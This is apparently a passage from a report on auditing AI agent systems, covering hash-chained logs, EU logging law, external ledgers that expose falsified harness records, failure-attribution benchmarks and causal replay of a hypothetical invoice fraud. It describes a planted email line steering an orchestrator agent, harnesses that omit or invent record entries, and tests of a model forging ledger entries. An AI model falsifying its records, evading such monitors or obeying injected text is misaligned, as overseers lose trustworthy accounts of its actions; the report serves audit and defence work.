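The recorder links the events in a hash chain and, in the main tests, builds a Merkle tree for every batch of 100. It then joins the root `M` of each batch `t` to the result for the previous batch:

`R_t = H(M_t + R_(t−1))`

Deleting a whole batch breaks this link. The system publishes each `R_t` on a public blockchain, where neither the company nor an intruder can change it. To test the layers, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each kind of attack:

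| Tampering | Hash chain | Merkle tree added | Published roots added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. A company could also show Harlow one internally consistent version of the log and the bank another, and only a published root would expose this.

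For each event, the whole system took about 48 microseconds at the median and used 512 bytes of storage. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper blockchains, at the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. Events are less secure until their batch is published, so at one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of activity that an intruder could rewrite. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the price to about $23.

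For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage to be enough. Two companies that already trust the same timestamping service can use that service instead. Few companies need a blockchain. A public one helps most when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust.

A sealed log proves that a record has not changed since the company sealed it, provided the hash used for comparison is safe. The record could still have been false when the harness wrote it, and the harness could have failed to record some actions. If the company loses the underlying data, the hash shows that a record existed but cannot restore its contents.

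Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search of a plain log for policy decisions returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the recorder's policy field returned only the relevant one. Plain text logs are a weak baseline, though, and a mature logging system would probably do better than they did.

### How ready current agents are

Nian and colleagues collected evidence on whether agent systems could support an audit. An automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Most of the findings concerned tools that accept arguments from the model without checking them. The scan's findings are about security rather than logs, but a tool that runs unchecked input may also let an attacker interfere with the records.

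Aegis, a monitor that some of the same researchers built, provides more direct evidence of feasibility. It checks each tool call before the call runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. That is far more than hashing alone would add, because Aegis also scans the call's contents, but it is little compared with the seconds that a model call can take. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

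They also tested what an auditor could recover without logs. Their method has each agent slightly favour certain words in a secret pattern, so that somebody with the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent in ordinary tests. In a harder test, with all agent names removed, the figure was 21% to 25%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The company has to set up the method before the run, and the method cannot recover an approval or a tool call. In the invoice case, it might show that the mail agent wrote a misleading sentence, but not whether the clerk approved the payment.

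### Private data in the record

A complete record contains a lot of data that the company would prefer not to keep, such as suppliers' bank details, employees' names and the full text of emails, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it at once.

An unkeyed hash may not hide the data it replaces. An eight-digit account number, for example, has only 100 million possible values, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. The `K-58` in the payment record stands for such a hash. It lets the auditor see that the same account appears in the email, the supplier record and the payment, without learning the account number.

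Some data has to remain readable, including the wording of a lost constraint or the arguments of a disputed call. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts this content and stores it apart from the hashes. It gives every event its own key, derived in two steps:

```
batch key  =  derive(master secret, batch number)
event key  =  derive(batch key, event number)
```

Each event's key is derived from the batch key, but the batch key can't be recovered from the event keys. An auditor who investigates three events gets three keys, which open only those events. But if a court ordered the batch key to be handed over, whoever received it could open the whole batch.

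Encryption also lets the company delete data without breaking the hash chain, by destroying the key and leaving the hashes in place. Destroying only the event key is not enough, because the batch key can regenerate it. By the same logic, the company must ensure that the master secret can't regenerate the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the EU's data protection law, which may also apply to the unencrypted details that remain, such as times and tool names.

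The safest way to protect data is to leave it out of the record. The recorder omits the model's written reasoning, partly because it may contain private information and some model providers forbid customers to log it. A company can also crop or redact screenshots before storing them.

Retention limits reduce the amount of data at risk, but they can conflict with the agents' memory. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if an agent forms a lasting memory from a session, the company must keep the session's record for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise an agent could act in 2028 on a note about Harlow whose source the company deleted in 2027. Giving the note the same expiry date as its source would avoid this.

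### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems that it classifies as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first is the uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The second is AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants is probably in the first group, while one that pays suppliers' invoices is probably in neither.

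Three articles deal with logs:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | Build it to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the purposes of the logs, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, it does not mention tool calls, approvals or sources, and it does not require hash chains. A plain log might therefore satisfy the Act without containing enough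 information for the auditor to explain a payment.

The six months are a minimum. According to the text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu and the European Commission's *Article 26*, the period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Since each party has to keep only the logs it controls, a company that rents agents from a vendor should make sure its contract gives it access to the vendor's logs.

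These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. A type of system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly.

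The amendment did not change the wording of the three articles, but it allows the European Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. It also confirms that data protection law still applies, so the AI Act does not entitle a company to keep every email indefinitely.

Standards may eventually specify in more detail what a log should contain. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

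Official guidance in the United States is also general. Ojewale and colleagues note that the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for records that support oversight and investigation. The National Security Agency gives more specific advice, which is to record each tool's version history. That history would help the auditor establish which tools were available, but the company would still have to decide how to record approvals, sources and rollbacks.

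## Checking the record and finding the failed step

A sealed record may have been false when the harness wrote it, so the auditor investigating the $4,200 payment has to establish whether the record can be trusted before using it to find the failed step.

### A false record with a valid seal

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept no record meant for such checks, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote.

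The researchers then modified the harness of aider, a coding agent, to write false records and protect them with a hash chain. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it from the false entries.

Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also leaves both out of the record when it rejects a call's arguments. With GPT-5.5, this happened in 19 of 28 runs. If the payments agent's harness had the same flaw, the auditor might never learn that the model had first tried to pay two accounts at once.

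Such gaps were uncommon overall. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But each one looked complete, so an auditor with only the record could not have identified it as misleading.

### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of coding runs. The models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. They did much worse at detecting tampering. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records, by removing, rewriting or adding an entry, and showed readers the altered and original versions separately:

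| Reader | Altered records flagged | Original records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged more of the altered records than any other model, but it also flagged two in five of the originals, so its warnings would be of little use. Claude raised few false alarms but missed half of the changes. The researchers had revised these forgeries until a strong model could not tell which copy was altered, even with both side by side. Cruder forgeries would probably be easier to notice.

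The models also overestimated how strong their evidence was. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. They marked a share 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check supported.

### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so other software can observe it at both points. Dai and colleagues placed a proxy between the harness and the model to copy every request and reply, and logged every process that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to the resulting ledger, and in their strictest test it could reach the model only through the proxy.

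Code then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Suppose the auditor of the invoice run had both:

| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model orders a change to Harlow's account | No entry | The record omits the order |
| Model requests a $4,200 payment | The same request | Match |
| No entry | Model reports that Harlow confirmed by phone | The record contains an invented report |

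A rewritten entry also shows up, because its new wording has no match in the ledger. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split it into entries, plus a list of exceptions for text that the harness legitimately adds, such as error messages.

For the strictest test, the researchers fixed all these rules before the runs and ran the checks on one record at a time, as an auditor would. The checks flagged 64 of 66 alterations. The reverse check, which looks for record entries missing from the ledger, flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, in which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

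In an earlier test, the checks reported 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions named in advance they also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Adding more exceptions after seeing those records reduced the 37 to one. A company would probably have to adjust the list of exceptions for its own harness, and a forger could try to hide entries in whatever the list exempts from checking.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a model that knew the rules could add false entries. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. They fixed this by allowing each ledger entry to match only one record entry, after which all 50 new attempts failed.

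### What the ledger cannot see

The company that runs the ledger could rewrite it, but it cannot change the model provider's own copies of the model calls, so an outsider can check the ledger against those. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the strictest test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. If the provider keeps no copies, an outsider has to trust the company.

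A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the record. To test this, the researchers changed the output of failing software tests to "passed" before the model saw it. The copied messages agreed with the false record, but the exit codes in the process log showed that the tests had failed. This exposed the false record in all 11 runs where tests had failed.

The ledger's only evidence of a run's last tool result, which the harness never sends back to the model, is the exit code of the process that produced it. In the invoice case, the last result may well be the bank's receipt, so the auditor should get the payment record directly from the bank. Similarly, the supplier database's own log would show when Harlow's account changed.

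A match proves that a message passed through the system, but not that the message was true. For example, the planted line in the email would appear in both accounts. The tests used five harnesses and covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. A company with four agents would need to observe all of them and any messages they exchange without calling a model.

### Finding the decisive step

Once the auditor trusts the record, they need to find where the run went wrong. The standard benchmark for this is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, each for one task, and Microsoft researchers designed one, Magentic-One, by hand.

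Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and its decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If `Z` is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the decisive step in run `τ` is the earliest step `t` for which:

`Z(τ) = 1   and   Z(τ with the mistake at step t corrected) = 0`

In the invoice run, the orchestrator's order to change Harlow's record is a better candidate for the failed step than the mail agent's report, which described the email accurately.

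The experts read the logs and judged what a correction would have done, without rerunning the systems. The work took them 84 hours, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They settled doubtful cases by discussion, but some labels may still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mostly with GPT-4o. The model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly picked which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log identified the responsible agent most often, 53.5% of the time, while reading step by step was best at identifying the decisive step but succeeded only 14.2% of the time.

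Three newer methods do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the log into a graph of which steps relied on which, then searches the graph. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also checks how each agent used the information it received. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses ordinary code to select related steps and remove repeated text before a model reads the log.

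| Method | Model | Algorithm-built teams | Magentic-One | Correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, 2025 | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% | No |
| Whole log, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% | No |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% | No |
| BLADE | Jev | 54.0% | 31.0% | No |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8% | 29.3% | Yes |

"Correct answer supplied" means that the method was given the output the failed run should have produced. The percentages imply that each of the three newer methods found the labelled step in 86 runs, or about 47%. Their scores may match partly because the labels on the remaining runs are doubtful, but it could also be a coincidence.

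Much of the progress comes from better models, since Claude Opus 5 scores 46.4% just by reading the whole log. The layout of the log matters more for weaker models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps taken by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's score on the algorithm-built teams rose from 20.6% to 48.4%.

Finding the failed step is still hard in long runs. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps, the best method in Luo and colleagues' comparison picked the labelled step in 23.6% of runs. It came within five steps of the labelled one in 36.2% of runs, which could still save an auditor a lot of reading.

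### High scores without finding the cause

A method may score well on these benchmarks without being able to find causes. Who&When Pro, a larger successor, contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators added one error to each successful run and kept the runs that then failed. Each label therefore marks an error that was tested as the cause of the failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the benchmark's single-agent part as nearly saturated.

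But inserted errors can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. It scored each step's written reasoning separately, so it could not have compared a claim with earlier evidence. In one of these systems, the written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so the last step with any reasoning was the faulty one 99.7% of the time.

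Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most nine. A company that trained a fault-finder on inserted errors could therefore get an excellent test score but poor results on real failures.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failures of customer-service agents. After each step, they checked whether the correct actions could still complete the task. An action made success impossible in only 66 failures (11.1%). In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the label marked the point where it stopped. A rule that always picked the last step therefore matched 67%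 to 96% of the labels in their data without using the content of any step. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

### Tracing an error backwards

Tracing starts from the harmful result and follows its inputs back. Suppose step 9 of the record is the $4,200 payment. Its account number came from the supplier record, which an agent had changed at step 6 on the orchestrator's instruction. That instruction was based on the mail agent's report, which repeated the email.

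The trace leads to the email but does not show which agent made a mistake. In an example from Guo and colleagues, one agent's code correctly identified two cities, and the next agent misread one of them. Blaming the source for the wrong answer would be a mistake. BLADE therefore checks whether each step misread its source, passed on an existing error, repaired one, or accepted an unverified claim. On the invoice run, it should clear the mail agent, which passed on the email accurately, and flag the orchestrator, which treated the claim as established.

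Checking how agents used information improved BLADE's accuracy more consistently than tracing dependencies alone. Tracing changed accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points across four sets of runs, and the checks added another 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set. But BLADE still relies on a model to judge what caused the failure, and it doesn't test whether a different decision would have prevented it.

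### Rerunning the invoice with one step redrawn

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) directly tests whether a particular step caused the harm. The method keeps everything before that step, has the same model make the decision again, and lets the rest of the run continue. It repeats this many times because a model's decisions vary, then compares how often the harm occurs.

Suppose the auditor replaces the bank with a simulation, works on a copy of the supplier database, and reruns the invoice 100 times from each step. These are invented results:

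| Step redrawn | Fraudulent payments in 100 reruns | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent's report | 61 | 51–70% |
| Orchestrator's order to change the record | 60 | 50–69% |
| Supplier-records agent's change | 100 | 96–100% |
| Payments agent's payment | 100 | 96–100% |

When the auditor redrew the orchestrator's order, 40% of reruns avoided the fraud that ended the original run. In this example, the mail agent's report appears to matter just as much only because the orchestrator makes its decision again whenever the auditor redraws the report.

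Shah's solution is to choose the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. Here, that step is the orchestrator's order, after which every rerun ended in fraud.

An effect of zero does not clear the supplier-records agent, because it obeyed the order every time and redrawing its decision never produced an alternative to test. The auditor can instead force the agent to refuse. If no fraudulent payments follow, the agent could have prevented the fraud by refusing, even though it never refused on its own. Shah's method also lets the auditor replace a tool result, for example with a copy of the email without the planted line. If the fraud then disappears, the line was also a necessary cause.

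### Shared causes and conflicting answers

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a fraudulent payment happens only if the orchestrator gives a bad order and the payments agent misses a warning, and each makes its mistake in 30% of redraws. If the auditor redraws one decision and keeps the other mistake in place, the fraud rate falls from 100% to 30%. Each decision then seems to account for 70 percentage points, or 140 in total, but the rate can't fall by more than 100.

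Shah divides the effect using the Shapley value, which averages each decision's contribution over every order in which the auditor could redraw them:

```
redrawn first      100% − 30%  =  70 points
redrawn second      30% −  9%  =  21 points
average            (70 + 21) / 2  =  45.5 points each
```

The 9% is the chance that both mistakes happen again (0.3 × 0.3). The two shares add up to 91 points, the whole reduction. In an artificial test with the same total effect, Shah's program estimated shares of 44 and 45 points, and almost nothing for a third step that had no effect.

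Other reasonable methods can pick a different step. Mahale compared Shah's rule with a method that keeps the original random choices in later steps, so that only the chosen step and its consequences change. The comparison used a simple simulated chain in which one step retrieved information and a later step acted on it. Shah's rule picked the acting step in all 60 tests, while the other method picked the retrieval step in 52. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became settled, and the other method finds the step whose own choice made the most difference.

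Mahale's method gave steps that had no influence an effect of exactly zero, but in about one run in ten it also gave zero to the retrieval step, which did have an influence. The retrieval step affected the outcome both directly and through a later step, and in those runs the two effects cancelled out. A zero in a single run therefore doesn't prove that a step had no influence.

Replay is also expensive. The four-step example takes 400 reruns, and a 156-step run would take 15,600. An auditor could save money by having a model read the log first and replaying only the most suspicious steps. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial examples, with simulated tools. The method's results on the invoice would depend on how closely the simulated bank and database matched the real ones, and on whether the company could still use the same model version.

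### Why the model's explanation is not enough

If the auditor prompts the orchestrator to explain why it changed Harlow's account, the model generates new text, not a readout of the process that produced the order. The explanation might be that the supplier had confirmed the new details. The model can also take its reason from the planted line in the email, which is still in its prompt.

Dai and colleagues did not count an agent's own words as corroboration when they scored explanations of a fault. A ledger can prove that the model gave a reason, but not that the reason was true. In the recall-vote experiment by Hsu and colleagues, social media comments shifted the agents' judgements even though the agents' written reasons rarely repeated those comments.

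The auditor can still test a stated reason by replay. Suppose the orchestrator's stated reason is a "verified" flag in Harlow's record. The auditor can remove the flag, keep the email and rerun the decision repeatedly. If the orchestrator orders the change just as often, the flag probably didn't cause the order. If removing the planted line stops the orders, the email is a much better explanation.

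Automated fault-finders can depend heavily on these explanations. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning from the logs, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 58.8% to about 15%. A convincing but false explanation might therefore mislead the fault-finder as well as the auditor.

### Cause and responsibility

Suppose replay shows that the orchestrator's order was decisive. That tells the company what to fix, but an agent cannot repay $4,200 or answer for a breach of contract. Several people and organisations may share responsibility:

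- The fraudster wrote the email.
- The clerk approved the payment, perhaps from a window that did not show the account number.
- A manager let agents change supplier accounts without a phone call.
- A vendor may have sold the company a harness that promised to block such changes.

Methods that search a log can only find steps recorded in it, so none of them would find the missing rule about phone calls. The auditor could add the rule and rerun the invoice. If that stopped every fraudulent payment, the company could have prevented the loss, but whether it had a duty to do so depends on its contracts, its policies and the law.

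The choice of method can also affect who is blamed. Naagarajan and Streif's test would probably identify the payment as the failed step, because the company could still have restored Harlow's record until the money left. The Who&When definition would identify the earlier order. If different vendors supplied the payments agent and the orchestrator, each vendor could cite the definition that favours it. Auditors should therefore state in their report which definition they used.

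Mahale points out that the right to an explanation of an AI system's decision, under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026, more than a year before the postponed logging duties begin. A rejected job applicant could therefore request an explanation from a company that kept no detailed log and might have little to offer except the model's own account.
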